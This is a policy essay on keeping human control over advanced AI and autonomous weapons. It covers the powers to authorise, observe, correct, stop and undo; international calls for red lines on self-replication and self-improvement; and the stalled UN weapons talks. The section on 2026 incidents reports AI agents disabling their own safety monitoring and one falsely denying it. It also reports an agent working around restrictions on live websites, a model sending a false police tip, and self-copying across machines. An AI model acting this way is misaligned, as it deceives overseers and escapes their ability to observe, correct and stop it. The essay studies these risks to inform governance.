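An AI agent that handles a firm's invoices might take 5,000 steps a day. At 20 seconds each, approving them would take nearly 28 hours, so one person could not do it even without sleeping. Frontier models in ordinary use mostly work like this. Human control over them has to mean ultimate control, which depends on five powers:

- to **authorise**: decide what the agent may do, for example which accounts it can pay from;
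- to **observe**: see what it is doing and has done;
- to **correct**: change how it behaves, and have the change last;
- to **stop**: shut down every running copy and cut off its access;
- to **undo**: restore an earlier version of the agent and reverse what it did, such as a wrong payment.

The White House defined "controllability" in June 2026 as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This probably includes stopping the system, but it does not clearly include undoing what the system has done, which is often impossible for a weapon.

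Self-replication and autonomous learning weaken these powers in different places.

| Power | If the system copies itself without approval | If the system changes itself without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | Copies run that nobody approved | The version that people approved is no longer the one in use |
| Observe | Nobody has a full list of copies | People can see its actions, but old tests no longer predict them |
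| Correct | A fix reaches only the copies that people find | Later learning may cancel the fix |
| Stop | Switching off one machine leaves the others running | Still works, if people know where the system runs |
| Undo | A remaining copy may repeat what people reversed | Possible if someone saved an earlier version |

Self-copying weakens the power to stop a system more than it weakens the other four powers. A system that learns on a single known machine may surprise its owner, but the owner can still shut it down and restore an earlier version. If a system can both copy itself and learn on its own, none of the five powers is secure.

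Designers deliberately build some weapons without a way for people to stop them after launch. For example, nobody can call back a drone that has no antenna. A limit on time or area, set before launch, can partly replace the missing communication link. If the drone has to shut down after 30 minutes, a mistaken launch can do harm for 30 minutes at most.

### Approving each act and holding a final veto

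If a person has to approve each act, a supervisor who falls asleep causes a delay, because the system waits for a response. If the person only has a veto, the system keeps acting while they sleep, which could be disastrous.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from aviation. When two aircraft are about to collide, there is no time for discussion, so pilots normally defer to the automatic collision-avoidance system, though they can still override it. Much of their responsibility comes earlier, because they are supposed to check before take-off that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. The designers have to make that check possible.

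The value of a veto depends on how quickly someone uses it. Suppose a shop's AI customer-service agent starts wrongly refunding £50 every two minutes. A manager who reads the log every hour stops it after at most 30 refunds, or £1,500. One who reads it at the end of an eight-hour day may find 240 refunds, or £12,000. The crew of a ship's gun has only seconds to veto its fire, and a veto can't recover a database that has already leaked.

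People can also hold a veto that they dare not use. If a hospital lets AI schedule its surgeries and then dismisses its schedulers, it can still switch the system off, but it would have to cancel surgeries to do so. Keeping a veto usable over time requires enough trained people and a working alternative.

It also matters who can disable the system. The June memorandum bars suppliers from disabling military AI, which protects soldiers from a company's sudden change of mind. But it leaves that power with officers who may understand the model much less well than the company that trained it, which weakens the link that the tracing condition requires.

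Most organisations will probably want both kinds of control. The firm with the invoice agent could require approval for payments above £10,000 and rely on a veto for the rest. The Senate draft applies the same logic to the most dangerous decisions. It would forbid AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow it to help choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use.

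### What AI agents did in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the breach happened in June and the Australian government learned of it in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

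Two later cases concerned people's ability to observe AI agents. Agents at OpenAI took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent in finishing a task, but it had no explanation that it found satisfactory. The motive matters less for human control than the result, because a manager who reads the log every hour cannot veto an action that the log omits.

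Anthropic reported similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In July, one of its smaller models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they objected that Anthropic had taken two months to find and report it.

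In these cases the agents went beyond what people had authorised, and the developers were slow to notice or to tell others. The developers' ability to stop the agents held up better. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and nothing in its account suggests that Claude resisted. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that people can fail to notice what a system is doing for weeks while still being able to switch it off, but weak evidence that they are about to lose ultimate control. They also come from companies that chose to look for incidents and publish them, and companies that don't look will have none to report.

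### Is the phrase too vague for law?

Critics of "meaningful human control" have a point. A UNIDIR paper noted that people had begun to use the phrase without saying whether they wanted to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Britain prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", but UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* criticised the British policy for lacking detail. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes a briefing in which even Article 36 treats "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement as the same idea as meaningful human control, or a similar one. If so, the American phrase, "appropriate" human judgement, differs less from the campaigners' "meaningful human control" than the diplomats who argue over them suppose.

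But law is full of vague standards. Human Rights Watch explains that lawyers decide whether an attack did too much harm to civilians by asking whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched it, and nobody has a formula for that either. Courts and military manuals give such words a meaning over time. Few cases involving autonomous weapons would ever reach a court, though, so each army would mostly judge its own control to be meaningful.

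A treaty could avoid this by using the phrase to state its aim and adding measurable duties. Examples are the Red Cross's limits on place and time, and records of how a system selected its targets. Tests with false targets could even measure an officer's attention. The Senate draft does only part of this. The Arms Control Association credits it with elaborating on human judgment, while NOTUS objects that it never details what that judgment would look like. Both are right, because the draft lists what the equipment must allow people to do but not how well they must do it.

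### What if people decide worse than machines?

Well-trained soldiers with several sources of information can still make terrible mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon hit the wrong place and two Rangers were injured. The US government has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can be more accurate than human targeting and reduce the risk to civilians.

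Ramos draws the opposite lesson. Software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but Ramos wants it to inform the decision, with a person making it. Autonomous weapons might work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But a child crouching by the road in a ruined street could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that no amount of data will let a machine judge which. That forecast is too confident, like the one Human Rights Watch made in 2016, though it fits the small models on today's cheap drones.

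The objection also depends on what the person is allowed to do. Suppose software picks 2 wrong targets in 100 and an officer working alone would pick 10. If the officer may replace the software's choices, the number of wrong attacks could rise from 2 towards 10. If the officer may only remove targets from the list, it can't rise above 2, however poor the officer's judgement is. Some military targets will be missed as a result, which is often acceptable for attacks on land. It isn't acceptable for a ship under missile fire, because one wrong refusal could sink the ship, so the case for letting the machine decide is strong there.

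"Worse" is also hard to define for some decisions. Testers can compare how well people and machines identify an army truck, but there is no right answer to how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge is worth. Article 36 argued that the law sets no fixed threshold for such decisions and depends on people who make a moral choice and can be blamed for it. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will find this unconvincing and will want to know how many extra deaths the principle causes.

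Even a machine that makes better individual decisions needs someone who can stop it. Human mistakes differ from officer to officer, but a thousand drones with the same software will make the same mistake on the same day. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time in tests can be wrong every time once the enemy finds its weakness. The objection is therefore a reason not to require human approval of each act in some settings, but people should still keep the power to withdraw the system when its record turns bad.

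## Who has called for such talks, and what do they ask for?

Chinese and Western scientists made the first detailed proposal in 2024. By the end of 2026, Nobel laureates, the UN's human rights chief and more than two dozen heads of state and government had also asked for people to keep control of advanced AI. Some of them want to forbid particular AI behaviours, while most governments ask only for testing, reporting and ways to shut systems down. None of these calls has legal force, and neither the United States nor China has signed the ones that governments wrote.

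### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western researchers that began in Britain in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines for AI systems. These covered self-copying or self-improvement, seeking undue power, helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, and being able to consistently mislead designers and regulators about whether a system might cross the other lines. The rule on deception supports the other four. For example, inspectors can't enforce a limit on self-copying if a model can hide that ability during a test.

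The IDAIS scientists also described how governments might enforce the lines. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or ability, to track what developers within its borders were building. It would also adopt safety rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and a country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

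They wanted researchers to develop tests for each line before there was a meaningful risk of an AI system crossing it. Only nine months later, the Fudan team reported that two ordinary models could copy themselves, and in May 2026 a model spread across four machines after one instruction. People had prepared those machines, so it is debatable whether the models acted without "assistance". But the Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, and on that reading some models have reached or already crossed it.

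At later meetings the scientists focused on verification and on what governments should do if prevention failed. In Venice in September 2024 they proposed that countries agree in advance how to respond to an AI emergency and fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for red lines on behaviour that outsiders could verify, and for an international body where national safety authorities would share information and agree on tests.

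### A deadline of December 2026

Two months after the Shanghai meeting, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* turned the idea into a public campaign and set a deadline of the end of 2026. The organisers wanted clear, verifiable red lines backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), argued that even countries with different plans for AI need to agree on "what AI must never do", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

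More than 200 people had signed the call by its launch on 22 September 2025. By July 2026 the campaign's French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, listed more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. Fifteen of the signatories had won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

Governments have not met the deadline and almost certainly won't. On 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, they had neither agreed on a red line nor begun negotiating a binding text for any of the three capabilities. Fifteen months was a short time, though governments have agreed treaties as quickly. Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on landmines in October 1996, and they signed one in December 1997. But a group of governments led that effort from the start, and the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty.

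CeSIA wants an international agency to enforce the lines, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA accepts that data centres are very different from nuclear plants but thinks some of the inspection methods would transfer. It sees the alternative as voluntary principles that companies will abandon or ignore.

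### From self-copying to self-improvement

In 2026 most new calls focused on recursive self-improvement, and hardly any still mentioned self-copying. One reason may be that company leaders were themselves warning about AI that does AI research.

The Rome Declaration came out of a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts at a papal estate outside Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026. More than 200 people attended, including AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Adibuah, in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI*, reports more than 200 signatories on 16 July. They include two winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026).

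The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and halt it, and that no government should permit it. This wouldn't cover a company where AI does 99 per cent of the research and an engineer does the rest, because the process isn't fully automated. It would also let a company automate everything, provided the company monitored the process and could halt it.

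The laureates were stricter about nuclear weapons. They said no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch one, and they called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control these weapons. They also asked for shared mechanisms, such as verification, that would let countries slow frontier AI together.

The declaration doesn't mention autonomous weapons in general, but Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 letter on AI, which inspired the meeting, does. Leo wrote that decisions to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists the meaning of "meaningful human control" among the problems that kept coming up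 at the meeting.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, joined the calls on 7 September. In a speech in Geneva, he said he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He promised to urge companies to reduce the risks, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He also wanted binding rules and independent oversight, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026).

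Türk asked the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains for international red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Some of the supplier countries have few frontier models but a lot of influence. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. A high commissioner can't give orders to companies or governments, so the appeal depends on states taking it up.

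On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three campaign groups (AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society) asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They wrote in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that Türk had already asked companies to limit it. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement.

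Their main complaint was that companies set, measure and judge their own limits. The dispute over whether Anthropic's research had sped up "by a factor of 2" is a good example of the problem. The signatories want governments to turn the companies' thresholds into a common one that independent experts verify. They also want:

- an authority that can make developers demonstrate safety, even for models they use only internally;
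- auditors who choose what to test and can publish what they find;
- an international response to serious incidents, including ways to shut systems down.

The rule about internal use matters most for self-improvement, because a company can spend months using an unreleased model to build its successor. A rule that applied only from release would not cover any of that work.

### What governments have asked for

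The leaders of Finland and Norway published their call for control of frontier models on 21 September 2026. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test that OpenAI ran. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel warned on the same day as the call that current safeguards were "unravelling".

The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise. The new international institution they suggested would also set standards and help verify them, but they asked UN members only to "explore creating" it. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and the other signatories didn't mention weapons, self-replication or self-improvement.

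Counts of supporters vary by date and source. The first list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government on 24 September. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the supporters on 22 September.

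Three of them signed the next declaration. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories, and four civil-society backers. By 10 November, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments. It no longer listed the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which left nine companies.

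The text also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list. The addition doesn't set up any inspections, but verification is usually among the hardest things to get into an arms-control text.

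Governments and companies promised in Paris to build a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and companies promised to be able to shut down the models they control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff.

The shutdown promise comes closest to ultimate human control. It would help with a research system that starts to misbehave inside a company's own data centre, but not with a copy on somebody else's server, which the company doesn't control, or with an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models but didn't agree on what to do about it.

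Britain's proposal came three weeks later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had offered his country as an honest broker for a global agreement in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails":

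- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham named recursive self-improvement as the danger, but none of the guardrails limits it directly. The first would limit it only if negotiators decided that people can't step in once AI does all the research. The fourth is too broad to test. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may add detail.

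### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN runs a separate process with two parts, neither of which can set rules. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, a little like the UN's climate change panel. Governments discuss such evidence with companies and researchers at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to hold its second meeting in New York in 2027.

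They are therefore useful mainly for giving governments a shared account of the risks. This could matter a lot in later negotiations, since countries that disagree about what AI can do will struggle to agree on a threshold. The warning about "unravelling" safeguards got attention but didn't persuade everyone. The next day, 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, Aguirre reported. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

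### The calls compared

| Date | Who made the call | Capabilities named | What they ask for | Legal force | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Scientists in Beijing | Self-replication and self-improvement | Red lines, national registers, international audits | None | Scientists from both, neither government |
| September 2025 | Red Lines campaign | All three, as examples | Agreed red lines by the end of 2026 | None | Neither government |
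| 16 July 2026 | Nobel laureates and other experts | Self-improvement, also nuclear launch | A way to monitor and halt self-improvement, a treaty on nuclear control systems | None | Neither government |
| July and September 2026 | UN dialogue and scientific panel | Civilian AI only | Shared evidence and discussion | Advisory | Dialogue open to both as UN members |
| 7 September 2026 | Volker Türk | Self-improvement, according to campaigners | Red lines from states that host or supply AI | None | A speech, with nothing to sign |
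| 21 September 2026 | Finland, Norway and other governments | None | Mandatory tests, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | None | Neither |
| 24 September 2026 | Three civil-society groups | Self-improvement | A verified threshold and an authority to enforce it | None | Neither government |
| 9 November 2026 | France, other governments and companies | None | Common tests, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | Political promise | Neither, though a US minister took part |
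| 30 November 2026 | Britain | Self-improvement | Agreement on four guardrails through the G20 | Proposal only | Not yet open for signature |

Autonomous weapons are nearly absent from the table because governments discuss them in a separate forum. Self-replication is missing from every text that governments wrote. A government that wants talks on all three capabilities would find support for each, but only the Red Lines campaign has listed them together, and only as examples.

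### Are the texts too vague?

CeSIA complained that the Paris declaration has little force because it contains no shared limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The wording supports this criticism. Companies will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows outsiders very little access today could continue to do so. The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this requires little of a company in a country without such standards.

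Suppose AI agents run all of a company's research for a month, while one manager reads a weekly summary and can switch them off. The Rome Declaration would allow this if a weekly summary counts as monitoring. The Manchester guardrails would allow it only if the manager could tell from the summary that something was wrong. The company would meet the Paris promise because the manager can switch the agents off. The civil-society groups would want an independent expert to measure the research against a threshold. A threshold would be much more useful to an inspector, but nobody has set one.

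Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September calls but wanted every country to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement. Clarke reported that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the Rome Declaration "a useful starting point" and said its value depends on governments turning it into rules.

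Supporters can reply that governments usually begin with broad principles. The Paris signatories have promised a testing framework and Britain has promised draft standards, both of which would be more precise than the texts so far. But the Paris text sets no date for the framework, so a government could support it indefinitely without working on it.

### Do the calls help the leading companies?

In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that people should take Anthropic's warnings seriously but not use them as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Rules can entrench large companies because small ones have to pay as much for the same tests. To use invented figures, tests costing $5 million would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50 per cent to the cost of a $10 million one. Large companies also have the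 staff to help write the standards.

The signatures in Paris only partly support this worry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but so did much smaller firms and Hugging Face, which depends on open models. Google and Meta, which would also gain from rules that keep out newcomers, did not sign.

The sponsors have partly answered the criticism in their texts. The Finnish and Norwegian call says that control should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, and the Paris signatories want to keep the benefits of open-weight models. Applying the duties only above a high capability threshold would also exempt most small companies until they can build models above it, which may not take long if training keeps getting cheaper.

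### Can a coalition work without Washington and Beijing?

The most serious weakness is that the two countries that build most frontier models are absent. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign.

Burnham proposes negotiating in the G20, where both countries are members. He hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to win support for tighter financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Παγουλάτος (2026), in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarised the obstacles listed by Politico, including American reservations, China's own ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because by 2009 the banks had already failed and governments were paying for it, whereas AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale.

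The G20 also works by consensus, which tends to weaken a text. *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, reported in early September that G20 members had approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" AI governance, and that China had signed. If that account is right, the United States and China will sign the same document, but perhaps only when it commits them to very little.

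Other governments could start without them. A coalition would have some power if it made market access depend on safety rules, as the Beijing scientists suggested, because AI companies want customers in Germany, Canada and Australia. Those countries could require tests of any model that a company sells there, wherever the company is based. Some companies might withdraw, but giving up the whole European market would be expensive.

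This works much less well for recursive self-improvement, which can happen inside a company before it has anything to sell. If a laboratory in San Francisco uses an unreleased model to build the next one, Germany can refuse the finished product but can't inspect the laboratory. The civil-society groups want an authority that covers internal use, and for most frontier laboratories only the US or Chinese government could let that authority's inspectors in.

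## Why have the UN talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in a body that acts only when no member objects, and the United States and Russia object to a treaty. In November 2026 nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating binding rules, but after a week of argument they accepted two more years of work on a document that may never become law. Governments also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and a treaty that used some of the proposed definitions would ban only weapons that no army wants.

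### One objection is enough

The CCW is a framework with 128 members and five protocols, each of which covers a particular kind of weapon or danger and binds only the members that join it. The closest precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because governments agreed on it before any army had used the weapon. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the laser protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference documents.

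Because members decide by consensus, any one of them can stop the other 127 from starting negotiations. Procedural decisions also need consensus, so a state can delay a meeting by objecting to its agenda, without having to defend its views on weapons.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia kept two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on unexploded munitions, from adopting their agendas in the week before the November conference. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Its real target was the European Union, an observer that had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually changed from an aspiration into a requirement.

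Consensus is useful because a text that the big military powers have accepted is more likely to change what they do. Russia called the CCW the best possible forum for the subject at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, and Britain called it "uniquely suited", according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. But waiting for consensus is only worthwhile if those powers eventually agree to something.

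### Twelve years of meetings

France brought the subject to the CCW, and states met there informally each spring from 2014 to 2016. Attendance grew from 87 states to 95, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant. Most delegations then believed the weapons did not exist yet. They spent much of their time debating whether to define the weapons before discussing anything else, and China insisted that "first, we must know what autonomy means".

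A formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles based on its work. These affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans stay responsible for using them, and that accountability can't pass to a machine, but they don't prohibit any weapon.

In 2023 the members asked the group to write the "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any state could reopen any paragraph until the last day.

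The group adopted its report in September 2026, but Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. 虎嗅网's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026) blames the United States and Russia, claiming that they removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably, for users to consider ethics, and for people to review targets identified by AI. The article is a reposted blog, so its details may be unreliable, but Austria's complaint fits its general account.

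The surviving text still calls on states to use these weapons under a responsible chain of human command and to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. States should also be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against operators trusting the machine too much. The Red Cross objected that the group had mostly restated general law and had not agreed on what to prohibit, 日本時事新聞 reported.

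Meanwhile, the General Assembly was voting on the subject in New York, where no state has a veto.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on states' views |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
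| October 2026 (disarmament committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations in the CCW |

Support for the resolutions has stayed high, even as they have become more demanding. The United States voted for the first two but against the third. In October 2026 it voted no with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, and China abstained. None of these votes could make the CCW act, so a government could vote yes in New York with little consequence.

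Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross asked governments in 2023 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. In March 2026, In den Bosch already expected governments to miss that deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026), which noted that even non-binding text was hard to agree on. They have now missed it, because the November conference didn't start negotiations.

### How to ban a weapon that nobody wants

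In 2016 France defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a mobile system that adapts to its surroundings, selects a target and fires lethal munitions, with no human intervention or validation and no link to the chain of command. Such a system could also learn by itself, which made its behaviour somewhat unpredictable. France added that no such weapon existed. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy was already on sale, so the French definition evidently excluded it.

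France and Britain thought such weapons might never exist. France argued that a weapon nobody could predict or contact would be "militarily useless", because a commander needs to know what is happening and stay in control of operations. If that is right, a ban using this definition would change nothing, because armies would not want the weapons it covered.

China's definition has the same difficulty. In papers of 2018 and 2022 it listed five features, and the 2022 paper used them to describe an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

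- it is lethal;
- people have no control over it during the whole of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations or targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

On the usual reading, China's ban would cover only weapons with all five features, so a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. The fourth feature narrows the ban even more. The laws of war already forbid weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, so China would in effect ban only a few of the weapons that are already illegal.

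The feature about learning is still useful because it connects the weapons talks with autonomous learning. But it is one of five conditions that must all be met, so it would not affect a learning drone that its crew could recall.

The expert group's 2026 description is much broader. It covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases in which people decide the specific target and timing of an attack. Some weapons used today fit some of the three descriptions but not others.

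| Weapon | France (2016) | China | Expert group (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Not covered, the crew supervises it | Not covered, the crew can switch it off | Probably covered |
| Drone with no antenna that looks for army trucks | Unclear, it has no link but does not learn | Not covered, it does not learn and looks for particular targets | Covered |
| Drone whose operator picks the truck and the moment | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
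| Drone that nobody can recall, that learns unpredictably and attacks anything | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly and still forbid only some of them. Some supporters of a narrow definition reasonably want to avoid outlawing the guns that protect ships, but a narrow definition could leave all other weapons without rules. In 2025 Austria warned that accepting a "low-quality definition" for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions for "decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that states needed both quality and consensus, and was confident that they could have both.

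### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty now favour a two-part approach that would ban some autonomous weapons outright and set conditions for all the others. This makes the definition less important. In 2022 France itself joined Germany and several other European states in proposing a ban on weapons that operate completely outside human control, along with rules for the rest.

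The argument is over which weapons to ban. Nearly every proposal includes weapons whose effects people can't predict or control. The Red Cross would also ban weapons that target people. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice".

Türk's wording could make a big difference for a drone that searches a road for army trucks. The drone is built to attack vehicles, but every truck has a driver. The Red Cross version would probably allow it, with limits on where and for how long it searches. A government that read "in practice" strictly might say that the drone targets people and ban it. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would be restricted but not banned under either wording.

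The approach gives armies a reason to accept a treaty, because they would keep most of their defensive systems. Opponents can reply that the ban on unpredictable weapons is unnecessary, since the law already forbids using weapons whose effects can't be limited. A ban on targeting people would be harder to negotiate. It would be a new rule, because soldiers may legally attack enemy fighters.

### Who wants what

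At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction or prohibition. It maintained that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce harm in war. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods, which could let a state call almost anything human control.

The United States gave more practical reasons in a working paper of 4 November 2026. It argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. The United States also repeated its argument that autonomy can protect civilians, and added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is fair, since treaties are slow to amend. The point about speed is weaker, because the American plan allowed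 until the end of 2029 for a first version, while seven other governments wanted a draft treaty within a year.

Israel has similarly argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can help armies obey it. India has called a binding treaty premature. It voted against the 2023 resolution because it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto.

China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and expected a mandate that everyone could accept. China thus left room for a treaty without calling for one, and it has shown no sign of making diplomatic sacrifices to get one.

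Ukraine is testing weapons that choose their own targets, and it is fighting Russia, which already uses them. It joined a working paper from the EU (2025) that called the CCW an essential part of the laws of war. This commits Ukraine to existing law but doesn't require it to give up a weapon that Russia would keep.

The countries that want a treaty answer that existing law wasn't written for machines that choose targets. The law requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may search before someone has to check the area again. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches" to such questions. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, wants rules that keep human control while assuring states that restraint won't harm their legitimate security interests, according to the Future of Life Institute. The big military powers doubt that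 rules can meet the second condition.

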